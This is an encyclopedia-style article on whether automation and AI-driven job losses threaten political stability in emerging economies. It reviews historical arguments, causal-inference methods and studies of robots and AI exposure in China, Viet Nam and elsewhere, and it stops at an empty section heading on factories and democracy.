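# Job losses from automation and political stability in emerging economies

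## The claim that automation can destabilise governments

Automation is the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do tasks that people used to do. For about two centuries, some economists and revolutionaries have argued that it can threaten the political order because machines eliminate jobs, or prevent new jobs from appearing, and the people left without work turn against their rulers. Most of the evidence on this argument comes from industrial robots, import competition and nineteenth-century farm and textile machinery. The evidence on AI is recent and limited.

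Today the argument mostly concerns emerging economies, meaning low- and middle-income countries that are industrialising or exporting services (the term covers developing countries generally). In *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga* (2026), Banga warned that if young people in these countries do not find work, the pressure on migration, fragile states and political systems will spread beyond their borders. About 1.2 billion of them will reach working age between 2025 and 2035, according to the SME Finance Forum's *The Global Jobs Challenge* (2026), probably the largest such cohort the world will ever see. In the World Bank's *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*, a public conversation, Banga spread the same 1.2 billion over fifteen years and compared them with a forecast of 400 million new jobs. The gap probably overstates the number who will look for paid work and fail to find it,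 since many will study, care for relatives or farm family land. The gap is also due mainly to demography, but automation might make even the forecast of 400 million jobs too high.

Informal employment matters as well as age. Much of the work in these countries comes without a contract, social insurance or legal protection. Schlogl and Sumner (2018), in *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army*, a study of automation in developing countries, note that a large informal service sector persists even in upper-middle-income ones. A street vendor who loses her income usually has no severance pay or unemployment benefit, and the state that might help her collects little tax from people in her position. Many of these countries have also grown, or hope to grow, by selling cheap labour to foreign firms. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) describes how English-speaking African countries courted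 outsourced office work for a decade, and argues that automation is now eroding their advantage by making it cheaper for firms in wealthier countries to do without their workers.

One argument against the claim is that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) mostly threatens office work, which is less common in poor countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk, against 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. But developing countries have about 80 per cent of the world's workforce, according to the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, so they have more at-risk jobs in total. Of every hundred workers in the world, roughly 3.6 hold an at-risk job in a developing country and 2.8 hold one in a rich country.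 The losses may also arrive before the gains. *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn about an International Labour Organization and World Bank study of exposure in 135 countries, reports that workers in developing countries whose jobs AI could take are often already online, while those whom it could help often lack reliable internet.

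### Lost jobs, missing jobs and jobs at risk

Displacement is the loss of an existing job because its tasks were automated, either at home or in a competing country. A garment worker in Bangladesh can lose her job because a factory in China installs sewing robots. Foregone jobs are jobs that would have existed without automation. Since nobody is laid off from them, they don't appear in layoff records, and the people who would have held them may never know.

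Exposure measures how far a technology could affect a job or a place, not how many jobs are lost. Estimates vary widely. For Ethiopia, Schlogl and Sumner cite a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that 50 per cent of employment is automatable and a World Bank estimate of 85 per cent. The same World Bank work, from 2016, judged two-thirds of all jobs in developing countries, about 1.8 billion, susceptible to automation, though it expected low wages and slow adoption to soften the effect. The newest estimate comes from Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who reports in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that roughly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, with no apparent impact on the job market so far.

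### Four steps from a machine to a fallen government

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Automation removes jobs or prevents them from appearing.
2. The people who bear the loss come to hold a grievance against the government or the social order. A grievance is a felt wrong for which someone is to blame, so hardship alone does not amount to one.
3. They act together.
4. Their action exceeds what the government can satisfy, outlast or suppress.

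Any step in this chain can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Indonesia's toll roads are an example from the start of the chain. When electronic payment replaced toll booth keepers on the country's motorways, some 20,000 jobs were at risk, and the finance minister suggested that automation might one day justify a universal basic income. Yet by early 2018, Schlogl and Sumner write, there were no reports of mass layoffs. The state-owned operator, Jasa Marga, promised to move the toll keepers to other posts and keep their permanent status. The firm may have hired fewer people afterwards, in which case automation reduced new hiring instead of displacing existing workers. Schlogl and Sumner also suggest that Jasa Marga may have avoided layoffs because it feared strikes, attacks on the new booths or political interference.

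People who lose work may blame an employer, foreigners, bad luck or themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on how AI might lead to organised conflict, describes a hypothetical split between "AI-loyalists" who gain from the technology and the groups it disempowers. In that conflict citizens would oppose each other, and the government could either take a side or mediate.

Shared anger does not lead to collective action on its own either. The same paper argues that collective action depends on political openings, mobilisation and how activists frame the problem, and it judges present protests against AI too small to halt the technology's spread. People can also leave. Banga warned that failing the young would "fuel instability, fuel unrest and fuel mass migration", a warning that ImpactAlpha's *Jobs, jobs, jobs* set beside recent youth uprisings. Migration may partly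 substitute for instability and unrest, since young people who have emigrated cannot join street protests at home.

Finally, even a large movement can fail. English workers wrecked machines on a great scale in the early nineteenth century, and according to Marx's chapter on machinery in *Capital*, the main political result was to give reactionary ministers a pretext for repression.

If each of the four steps followed from the previous one half the time, the whole sequence would happen one time in sixteen. The one-half is invented, but it shows how four fairly plausible steps can make an improbable sequence. The calculation is too strict in one respect, because job losses can also help bring down a government by adding to anger over food prices, corruption or a stolen election. It is then hard to say how much they added.

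### What "instability" lumps together

Writers on the subject use "instability" for at least five outcomes, which differ in gravity and in how well anyone can measure them.

| Outcome | What happens | Usual measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral upheaval | Voters desert the incumbents or established parties at a scheduled election | Vote shares by district | Countries without competitive elections; people who stop voting |
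| Strikes and protest | People withhold labour, march or riot | Official strike statistics; counts of events in news reports, such as those of the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project | Stoppages in informal work; places with few reporters; often the size of the crowd |
| Crime and violence | Theft, killing or recruitment into armed groups rises | Homicide rates from police and death records | Theft and extortion that victims never report |
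| Fall of a government | Those in office lose it outside the normal timetable, with the rules of politics intact | Lists of leaders and how each left, such as the Archigos dataset | Pressured resignations that count as regular exits; governments that survive by giving in |
| Regime breakdown | New rules replace those by which a country is governed, or the rules collapse | Yearly scores of political institutions, such as Polity or V-Dem | Slow erosion that changes no formal rule |

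The rows are different outcomes, and one does not necessarily lead to the next. A country can have rising homicide and a secure president for decades, and an election that removes a ruling party may be a sign that the system works. A finding about one row is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, evidence that factory closures raised crime does not show that they endanger the state.

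The measures also all rely on newspaper reports, so a district with more newspapers can appear to have more unrest than it does. Similarly, unrest will appear to fall when a government censors the press, even if the amount of unrest has not changed.

### Who has made the claim

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his day, at first believed that machines benefited every class, since the money they saved would soon employ the dismissed workers elsewhere. In 1821, he added a chapter to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say that he had been wrong.

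Ricardo's proof is a worked example. A capitalist owns £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. Each year his workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000, which leaves £2,000 of profit. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. He takes his £2,000 as usual and is exactly as rich as before, with £7,000 in buildings and tools, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 in necessities, so he has no financial reason to avoid the change. But he now has only £5,500 to pay wages, down from £13,000, and must dismiss more than half of his workers.

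Ricardo attached conditions that later pessimists often leave out. His example supposes a sudden invention, whereas real ones come gradually and mostly use new savings. Cheaper goods also let owners save more, and in time they use those savings to hire people again. He also thought that no state could safely discourage machinery, because capital would then go abroad, along with all the jobs. He held that workers' hostility to machines rested on sound economics, but he did not predict that they would rebel.

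Karl Marx made this claim in *Capital Volume One*, first published in 1867. He argued that ownership would concentrate in fewer and fewer hands while misery and revolt grew, until the working class expropriated the owners, which would amount to a complete breakdown of the regime. Workers would be able to act together because the factory itself disciplines, unites and organises them. This part of the argument is weaker for today's poor countries. Marx's rebels have jobs and work side by side in large plants, whereas people whom a machine has pushed into street trade, or who never entered a factory, don't get organised in this way. The economist Dani Rodrik builds on this difference to argue that countries which lose industry early may never form the organised workforce that pressed for democracy elsewhere.

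A century later Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, extended the argument to electoral politics. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) observed that American manufacturing workers had taken part of the gains from machinery as leisure. Their average week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then stopped shortening. He argued that further labour-saving would therefore produce involuntary unemployment and growing social tensions. He wanted shorter hours and income support, and noted that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. In a 1983 passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist in *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he added that farmers could replace horses with tractors without causing a political problem because horses cannot vote. Leontief saw voting as the way displaced people obtain a share of what the machines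 produce. It works less well where elections are unfree or the government has little money to redistribute.

Schlogl and Sumner applied the argument to developing countries and made it milder. They adapted a 1954 model by W. Arthur Lewis, in which workers leave low-productivity farming for modern industry and wages stay near subsistence until the surplus of labour runs out. Their version divides the economy into jobs that machines do easily and jobs that resist automation. Robots act in the first part like an endless supply of extra workers, the "reserve army" of their title, and push people into the second part, mostly services, where crowding holds wages down. They expect stagnant pay and lost industry more than mass unemployment, and on politics they say only that the social contract may come under strain. Because people in this scenario still have work, it is harder to say what they would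 protest against.

The most recent version of the claim concerns AI and works through a different mechanism, public finance. Isabel Ortiz, a former director at the International Labour Organization, and Bill Shoulder, an AI engineer, argue in *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State* (2026) that AI removes middle-class jobs, so tax and social security revenue falls just as more people need help. In their account, governments then cut services, trust in democracy erodes, and authoritarian control gains appeal. This does not require an uprising, and the people who break the rules may be the ones in office. Ortiz and Shoulder do not predict that governments will fall, and they stress that taxing AI's profits and widening social security could prevent the whole sequence. Theirs is an opinion article, and it cites an IMF estimate of jobs at high risk in emerging markets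 but then describes the matching figure for low-income countries, 18 per cent, as jobs "lost". Their argument also assumes a welfare state, which is more limited where most work is informal.

### The case against

Opponents make two claims, that technology raises employment in the end and that unrest over machines has been rare. The first has mostly held up. Machines lower costs and prices, which raises sales and creates demand for more workers, some of them making new products. Schlogl and Sumner cite an Asian Development Bank estimate for twelve Asian economies between 2005 and 2015, in which modern machine tools and information technology eliminated 101 million jobs a year while higher demand created 134 million. Forecasts of lasting job losses have often been wrong. VoxEU's *The race between machines and humans* recalls John Maynard Keynes warning of "technological unemployment" in 1930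 and Robert Heilbroner announcing in 1965 that machines were gradually making human labour redundant. American unemployment was near 10 per cent when Leontief wrote his warning in 1982, but it fell to 5.5 per cent or lower several times in the following decades. Inequality did rise, as the blog Conversable Economist points out. The blog adds that farming's share of American workers had dropped from between 25 and 30 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent in about fifty years, an upheaval as great as any Leontief feared, yet the American system of government survived.

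The best-known sceptics of a link between automation and unrest are Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015). In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, they say they think historians have greatly exaggerated the role of fear of machines even in England's classic cases of machine breaking. Caprettini and Voth (2018), in *Rage against the machines*, agree that evidence linking technological unemployment to unrest had been "conspicuously absent", but they supply some from the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, in which English farm labourers smashed threshing machines.

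How reassuring this is depends on how long recovery takes. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) accept that industrialisation raised living standards, but point out that power looms displaced several hundred thousand skilled handloom weavers in only a few decades. Küsters and Schneider propose that economists stop using "technological unemployment" without stating how long it lasts and how many people it affects, which would reduce much of the disagreement. A government can fall in the third year of a recovery that takes thirty. Economists are also less confident than they were in the optimists' view of the long run. In August 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI带来的最大风险，200位AI专家及经济学家联名警告* on a statement by more than 200 economists and AI experts, including sixteen Nobel laureates, who expect large long-run benefits from AI but warn that markets alone could leave many ordinary workers behind.

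Most of the reassuring historical evidence comes from countries that owned the new machines. If a robot abroad undercuts a factory in a poor country, the extra demand and new occupations may also appear abroad. According to the Russian site Lenta.ru in *Глава Всемирного банка оценил угрозу массовых увольнений из-за ИИ* (2026), Banga considers mass AI layoffs in emerging markets possible but so far unproven.

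### Separating cause from coincidence

Even if towns that lost more jobs also had more protests, the job losses might not have caused the protests. A corrupt mayor might have driven employers away and angered residents at the same time. Causation could also run the other way. Caprettini and Voth note that landlords who feared riots may have bought fewer machines, which would hide part of the machines' true effect.

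To isolate automation's effect on political stability, researchers look for an instrument, a source of variation in the cause that affects the outcome only through that cause. For threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth used soil suited to wheat and streams strong enough to supply power. For modern job losses, researchers usually use a shift-share design, which predicts each place's shock from its earlier mix of industries and the national or worldwide change in each industry.

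For example, in a hypothetical country of a hundred towns, 40 per cent of workers make garments in fifty towns and 10 per cent do in the other fifty. Sewing robots then cut garment employment worldwide by 20 per cent, while employment in other industries stays the same. Each town's predicted job loss is its garment share times the worldwide fall, which is 0.40 × 20 = 8 per cent in the garment towns and 0.10 × 20 = 2 per cent in the rest. Actual losses, which also reflect good and bad local events, average 9 and 5 per cent. Over the next few years, the garment towns average five protests each and the others two. That is three more protests for four more percentage points of job loss, or 0.75 protests per point. Corrupt mayors do not affect this estimate as long as they are equally common in both groups.

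The method fails if garment towns differ in some other way that leads to protest, such as stronger unions or a younger population. Good studies therefore check whether protest levels in the two groups were already diverging before factories adopted robots.

A second limit, which matters more for the fate of governments, is that the design compares towns with one another, so it cannot detect anger that rises equally everywhere. Researchers can use it to study votes, strikes and crime across hundreds of places because these differ from town to town. But governments fall rarely, and for the whole country at once, so to study this researchers have to compare whole countries or reconstruct single cases, and a clean instrument is much harder to find.

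## How many jobs automation has removed in emerging economies

The argument that automation endangers governments starts with people losing jobs they already hold. In an emerging economy, this can happen in three ways. A local factory can install machines that do its workers' tasks. A factory in a rich country can install them and stop buying from the emerging economy, which economists call reshoring if production moves back to the rich country. Software, now including AI, can take over services that the emerging economy sells abroad, such as answering customers' calls or writing code. Researchers know most about the effects of machines in local factories.

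Most careful studies of automation cover industrial robots, because the International Federation of Robotics collects figures from robot suppliers for each country, industry and year. The federation counts programmable machines that can do several tasks, such as welding, painting and assembly, without an operator. It does not count harvesters, automatic looms or payroll programs, so the studies leave out much automation, including perhaps most of that in the poorest countries.

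The figures also don't show where in a country the robots are. Researchers estimate this with the shift-share method. If 20 per cent of a district's workers make electronics, and electronics factories nationwide have five robots per thousand workers, the district's exposure is 0.2 × 5, or one robot per thousand workers, assuming its other industries have none.

### Robots in local factories

China has bought more industrial robots each year than any other country since 2013. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones there, replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016. The number of workers dismissed may be lower, because a factory can also cut jobs by not replacing people who retire or quit.

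Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, followed the same Chinese people through household surveys between 2010 and 2016. They calculated each city's exposure to robots from its industries in 2000, before robots were common. They used robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument because a rise in robot purchases in, for example, the German electronics industry probably reflects better and cheaper robots and has little to do with local events in a Chinese city.

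"How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots? Evidence from China" found that one standard deviation more exposure to robots lowered a person's chance of having a job by 6 percentage points, or 7.5 per cent of the average. Unemployment rose by about 5 points, and another 1 per cent of people stopped looking for work. Hourly pay fell by 9 per cent, but people who kept working worked 14 per cent more hours, so their yearly income hardly changed (0.91 × 1.14 is about 1.04, which is not significantly different from 1). The losses were greatest among less educated workers, men, and people in middle age or older. Many older workers retired early, while younger ones took technical courses. Families kept up their spending by borrowing about 10 per cent more, which suggests that some of the hardship was postponed.

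A standard deviation measures how widely exposure varies in the sample, not the number of robots, so multiplying 7.5 per cent by China's workforce would not give the total number of jobs lost.

The result in Viet Nam was nearly the opposite. The number of robots per factory worker grew more than thirtyfold there between 2010 and 2022, one of the fastest increases in the world. *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026) compared Vietnamese districts from 2014 to 2020 with much the same method, using robot adoption in 56 other countries as the instrument. One more robot per thousand workers raised a district's employment by 6.5 to 9.7 per cent and its average hourly wage by 2 to 4 per cent. The average number of robots per thousand workers rose by only about 0.75 between 2011 and 2020, so the effect in a typical district was smaller.

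For each extra robot per thousand workers, formal employment (jobs with pension contributions) fell by about 15 per cent among workers with only primary schooling. Many of them took informal work or moved to other districts, which is probably why unemployment among them did not rise noticeably.

Arias and colleagues used these estimates to calculate rough national figures for 2018–22. They estimate that robots created about 255,000 formal jobs for people with higher education (range 39,000 to 471,000) and displaced about 66,800 low-skilled formal workers (range 15,000 to 119,000), some 2 per cent of that group. Both figures are uncertain, and both compare districts with above-average exposure to an average one. Even 119,000 displaced workers is a small number compared with other changes in the same economy. Farming, forestry and fishing lost 6.8 million workers between 2010 and 2020, roughly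 fifty times as many per year as robots displaced on the central estimate, while manufacturing and services together added 10.7 million.

The size of the Vietnamese employment gains is open to doubt. Electronics and electrical equipment account for 85 per cent of the variation behind the estimates, and electronics was at the centre of Viet Nam's export boom as multinational firms spread their production beyond China, so districts full of electronics factories might have grown even without robots. The employment gain remained when the researchers controlled for trade with China, foreign ownership and special economic zones, and when they dropped each robot-heavy industry in turn. But their separate analysis of registered firms found a gain of only about 1 per cent per extra robot per thousand workers. The survey of firms leaves out informal and self-employed workers, so the two figures need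 not match, but it is hard to be confident in anything beyond the direction of the effect.

*Labour market effects of robots*, an Economic Research Forum column in which the researchers summarise their own work, uses official Turkish records that link firms to their employees. Districts with established manufacturers tended to add jobs as robots spread, although some estimates showed no effect. But manufacturing workers who already had jobs when the robots arrived spent less time in employment, mostly because they were less likely to stay with their original firm. Those who did stay earned more in industries with more robots.

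A rise in a district's total employment does little for a machine operator who lost his job there, which matters for any link between automation and unrest. Robots mostly benefit different people from those they harm, and in Viet Nam many of those who gained had only recently moved to the area.

Evidence from other countries is patchier. Arias and colleagues group the results of Irene Brambilla and co-authors' study of robots in Latin America with China's, as evidence that robots mainly harm vulnerable workers. In both Latin America and Viet Nam, men were better placed than women to get the new formal jobs. In Indonesia, by contrast, Massimiliano Calì and co-authors found that robots increased manufacturing employment because more productive factories grew and needed more people, according to the Economic Research Forum.

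### Why robots cost jobs in one country and add them in another

The number of jobs robots remove from a factory depends largely on how many more goods it can sell once robots have made them cheaper. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 radios a week, and robots cut the labour in each radio by a fifth. The factory now needs only 80 workers for the same output. To keep all 100, it must sell 1,250 radios, a quarter more. If the robots lower the price by 10 per cent, sales have to rise by 2.5 per cent for every 1 per cent off the price.

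A firm that sells to the whole world can automate without cutting jobs by taking orders from its rivals, but a firm whose home customers already own its product probably can't. The four Vietnamese industries with the most robots made 32.5 per cent of the country's exports in 2015 and 41.5 per cent in 2022, and registered firms exported about 8 per cent more for each extra robot per thousand workers in their district. Vietnamese firms may have taken some of those orders from factories in other developing countries. If so, the job losses would appear in places that had installed no robots.

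Growth in China's manufactured exports fell from 30 per cent in 2010 to minus 7 per cent in 2016, the same years in which Giuntella and colleagues found job losses. The slowdown also brought more strikes. In *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) examined whether robots made it better or worse for workers. They measured robots using customs records of each prefecture's robot imports, which is more direct than inferring where robots are from local industries. They then compared prefectures that started with many robots with those that started with few, for an export shock of average size.

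Robots raised employment slightly, by about 0.16 percentage points in a prefecture at the 75th percentile for robots relative to one at the 25th. Firms in prefectures with more robots sold more within China, which made up for some of the lost foreign orders. Their extra hiring favoured managers with degrees.

Ma and colleagues compared total employment in prefectures hit by falling exports, while Giuntella and colleagues followed individuals in the same country over the same years. Their findings seem to contradict each other, but total employment in a prefecture can hold steady if employers hire graduates while older machine operators retire early. The two groups also measured the location of robots differently, which may explain some of the gap.

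Robots can also fill jobs for which employers cannot find workers. If a factory buys a welding robot because it cannot find welders, nobody loses a job. Firms in ageing countries install more robots partly because they lack middle-aged workers for manual production. Of the emerging economies in the Vietnamese study's data, Thailand has one of the oldest populations, close to South Korea's, while India, the Philippines and Viet Nam are among the youngest. In the youngest countries, robots would compete with people who are available and need the work. Ageing does not protect everyone, however, since less educated workers in China lost out even as the population aged and wages rose.

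The stage of industrialisation also matters. Viet Nam was still moving people out of farming and into their first factory jobs, so new plants opened while old tasks disappeared. Its robots were also confined to a few industries. The four with the most robots employed about 3 per cent of Vietnamese workers in 2020, whereas textiles employed 8.8 per cent and used very few robots, as it does worldwide. The Vietnamese study therefore gives little idea of how cheap sewing robots would affect jobs. The gains may also fade as robots multiply, since the employment estimates are larger when the most heavily robotised 1 per cent of districts are excluded.

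Most of these studies compare places, so they also cannot give a national total of jobs lost or gained. Suppose two districts have 100,000 workers each, and robots arrive in the first. The first district grows to 107,000 workers, but 4,000 of them moved there from the second, which shrinks to 96,000. The districts' growth rates differ by 11 percentage points, but the country has gained only 3,000 jobs, or 1.5 per cent.

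In Viet Nam, each extra robot per thousand workers raised migration into a district by about 14 per cent. The share of residents with a job did not change, because the population grew along with employment. Arias and colleagues found that wages and self-employment also rose in districts near the robots, so a comparison of neighbouring districts would miss some of the gain. They think their figures understate the national benefit. They may be right, but their method cannot establish whether they are.

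### Robots in rich countries

A poor country can lose factory jobs to robots installed abroad. Suppose, using invented figures, that an American firm needs a car part that takes an hour to make. The hour of labour costs $25 in the United States and $5 in Mexico. Shipping, tariffs and delays add $8 to the Mexican part, so it costs $13 and the firm buys it from Mexico. Then a robot becomes available that does three-quarters of the work for $4 a part. The American part now costs $10.25, made up of $6.25 in wages and $4 for the robot. If the Mexican factory uses the same robot, its part costs $13.25, made up of $1.25 in wages, $4 for the robot and the same $8 for shipping, tariffs and delays. Adopting the robot may therefore not save the Mexican jobs, because low wages save less money when a part needs little labour, and the $8 stays the same.

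Marius Faber compared local labour markets in Mexico whose industries faced different levels of competition from foreign robots, and found that stronger competition reduced employment. Studies of Colombia examine the same effect. Ma and colleagues list several other studies that found automation in rich countries moved production back to those countries and lowered employment and wages in developing countries.

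Robots can replace work that firms would otherwise offshore, but a study by Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb suggests that they can also increase offshoring. If robots make an American car cheaper, the firm sells more cars and may buy more foreign parts that robots still cannot make. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry, depending on how much of the product still requires manual work.

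Viet Nam's export boom happened while factories in rich countries were adding robots quickly, so reshoring has not closed off manufacturing to poorer countries in general. But the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that low wages could become less of an advantage as robots become able to do more complex tasks, which would make it harder for some countries to create factory jobs through cheap exports.

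### Jobs exposed to AI

The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk in poorer countries and 14.2 per cent in rich ones. To produce these estimates, researchers judge how many of the tasks in each occupation AI could do and rank occupations by this exposure. AI is more likely to replace workers in occupations with high exposure and to help them in occupations with medium exposure. The World Bank places 16.2 per cent of jobs in poorer countries and 18.7 per cent in rich ones in the medium group, so poorer and rich countries differ much more in jobs at risk than in jobs that AI could improve.

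These categories are easy to confuse. The foreword to the World Bank's study gives the share of rich-country jobs open to automation as more than a third, which is close to the high and medium groups combined.

Even 4.5 per cent may be too high. *Disruption without dividend?* (2026), the 135-country study by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler that Dawn reported on, used surveys of skills and found that workers in developing countries do far fewer of the non-routine analytical tasks that generative AI mainly targets, even within highly exposed occupations. For example, an accountant in a small firm in Accra may spend much more of the day on paper receipts than one in London.

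*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) covers automation of every kind. It used a language model to judge, separately for each of 124 economies, whether available technology could realistically take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 tasks. The share of tasks judged "exposed" in this sense ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of the judgments would have been "exposed" under American conditions but were not under local ones, compared with 6.7 per cent in rich countries.

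A language model's scores are not strong evidence by themselves, but these predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed scores did in 11 of the 12 countries where the researchers could check. The scores are for tasks, not workers, so China's 61.6 per cent does not mean that three in five Chinese workers are at risk.

Garg and colleagues also found that more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries, such as processing a standard form, are ones that ordinary rule-based software could do. A ministry that moves its licence applications online can do without many of its clerks, even if it uses no AI. In every country, tasks where technology would purely replace labour outnumbered those where it would purely assist.

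The World Bank projects that the share of employment exposed to AI in low- and middle-income countries will reach 25 per cent by 2035 if AI progresses moderately, and more than 50 per cent if AI becomes capable of routine manual work. Both figures include jobs that AI would help with.

So far the losses are small. A study of online job advertisements in 84 economies, reported by the World Bank, found that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, advertisements for jobs that AI can easily replace fell sharply in rich countries. In the other economies, the fall was much smaller and not statistically significant. Georgieva's October 2026 assessment found no apparent effect on the job market as a whole. She also cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations fell by about 10 per cent. The region includes rich countries such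 as Japan and Australia, so this figure does not describe emerging economies alone.

Both of her findings can be true. If employment fell by 10 per cent in every job at high risk in low- and middle-income countries, the loss would be 0.45 per cent of all employment, which normal economic fluctuations would easily hide. Advertisements are also limited as evidence. They mostly cover formal jobs that firms fill online, and a drop in advertisements means fewer hires, which affects young jobseekers before people with jobs.

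### Call centres and software

Job losses too small to see in a national total can still be large for one industry. Business process outsourcing, in which companies pay firms abroad to run their call centres, customer support and back offices, has created many jobs in India and the Philippines. Much of this work involves handling text and speech that follows set patterns, which generative AI does well.

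The clearest numbers come from South Asia, where the World Bank analysed the job advertisements of about 196,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell by 1.6 per cent at firms at the 75th percentile of AI exposure, relative to firms at the 25th percentile. Monthly listings fell much more, by about 20 per cent, for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. The slowdown was stronger in subsidiaries of multinationals and firms with foreign customers than in purely local firms. This may be because multinationals can easily move automated tasks between countries, though local firms had also been slower to adopt AI.

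Freelancers seem to have lost work faster. One large online platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. The figure covers only that platform, and some of the work may have moved elsewhere.

AI could also increase outsourcing, for the same reason that robots increased factory work in Viet Nam. Customer support agents with an AI assistant handled 15 per cent more work in one trial by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors. A call centre with a fixed number of calls would need about 13 per cent fewer agents, but its lower costs might attract new clients. The trial tested software that helps human agents, however, and the threat to the industry is software that handles the whole call. Better machine translation might also let people sell services in languages they speak poorly. That would help newcomers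 to the industry and could weaken the advantage of countries that now rely on their workers' English. Some studies find that AI raises outsourcing to developing countries, some find no measurable effect, and others find a fall.

If many of the industry's workers leave each year, firms can reduce employment by not replacing them. The first sign of decline would then be fewer vacancies, which the South Asian figures show. Layoffs might come later or not at all.

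In Kenya, services highly exposed to automation, such as information technology, finance and professional services, provided only 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as regional centres for exported services. Youth unemployment in some countries in their region exceeds 25 or 30 per cent and is highest among the educated. For graduates in these countries, a job in a call centre or software firm may be one of the few formal jobs they can get without emigrating.

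## Jobs that are never created, and the young people who needed them

In a country with a young population, automation may do most of its harm without causing any layoffs. Suppose a country has one million factory workers, and factory employment would grow by 8 per cent a year if factories kept their old machines. With new machines, and too few extra orders to make up the difference, it grows by only 2 per cent a year. After ten years the country has 1.22 million factory jobs instead of 2.16 million. All of the original workers may have kept their jobs, but the 940,000 jobs that were never created nearly equal the original workforce.

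A slowdown in factory hiring might cause little trouble in an ageing country, where few young people are looking for work, but in a young country hundreds of thousands leave school every year and find few factory vacancies. Researchers usually estimate the number of jobs that were never created by comparing a country with others that reached the same income earlier.

### Factory employment peaks earlier and lower

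As a country grows richer, the share of its workers in factories usually rises, then falls as people move into services. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2015), Rodrik traced this pattern in 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012. Before 1990, the factory share of employment in a typical country peaked at 21.5 per cent, when income per person was about $12,100. After 1990, it peaked at 18.9 per cent, when income per person was about $4,400, roughly a third of the earlier level (both incomes are in 1990 prices, adjusted for the cost of living).

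The turning points of individual countries are less certain, because Rodrik judged from each country's figures where the decline began. The working paper puts India's peak at an income of about $700, while BRICS Magazine's *Postindustrial False Start* gives $2,000. Both are far below the $9,000 to $11,000 at which, according to the magazine, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden began to lose factory work.

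Rodrik also found that, with income and population held constant, the average country's share of workers in factories was 11.7 percentage points lower after 2000 than in the 1950s. The share fell most in Latin America, by 13 points, and did not fall significantly in Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa, excluding Mauritius, a successful exporter of manufactured goods, it fell by about 3.5 points from a much smaller base.

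Rodrik attributes the decline mainly to technology in rich countries and mainly to trade in poor ones. In rich countries, productivity grows faster in factories than in the rest of the economy and factory goods get cheaper, but customers don't buy enough more of them to keep all the workers employed. The United States fits this pattern: the factory share of employment fell from around a quarter in the 1950s to less than a tenth, while manufacturing's share of output, at constant prices, stayed about the same.

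A small developing country sells at prices set on the world market. If its factories become more productive, they can sell more at the same price and hire more people, so automation at home should increase factory employment. What hurts them is a fall in the world price. In Rodrik's model, the factory share of employment grows only if

change in the world price of manufactures + productivity growth in factories − productivity growth elsewhere

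is greater than zero, where the price is relative to other goods. Suppose productivity grows by 3 per cent a year in a country's factories and 1 per cent in the rest of its economy, while the world price falls by 3 per cent. The sum is −3 + 3 − 1 = −1, so the factory share shrinks even though the factories are improving quickly. Rodrik's evidence for this explanation is that Latin America lost output share as well as employment share, which technology alone would not cause. Rodrik (2017), in *Premature Deindustrialisation in the Developing World*, adds that countries with smaller manufacturing sectors moved away from manufacturing to a larger extent.

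Trade and technology are therefore not really separate causes. If a garment factory in Ghana closes because imports have become cheaper, Rodrik's method counts the loss as a trade effect, even if machines abroad made the imports cheap. Rodrik does not estimate how much of the price fall came from machines and how much from low wages in Asia. The data end in 2012, before robots had spread far in developing countries, so they mostly cover older kinds of automation.

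Two later studies challenge Rodrik's finding. *The Importance of Manufacturing in Economic Development* (Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets, 2017) found that manufacturing's share of world employment had changed little since 1970, but that factory work had moved to a few very populous countries, above all China. Rodrik's averages don't show this shift because they give a country of two million people the same weight as China. *A Manufacturing (Re)Naissance?* (Kruse et al., 2022) used newer data and found that the factory share of employment had risen again in many African and Asian countries since the 2000s, though much of the growth in Africa came from small, unregistered workshops.

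Both challenges make the global picture look better, but they offer little reassurance to a government in Latin America, since a factory job in Guangdong doesn't help a school-leaver in Lima find work. The African recovery is also mostly informal work.

### Factories, unions and democracy

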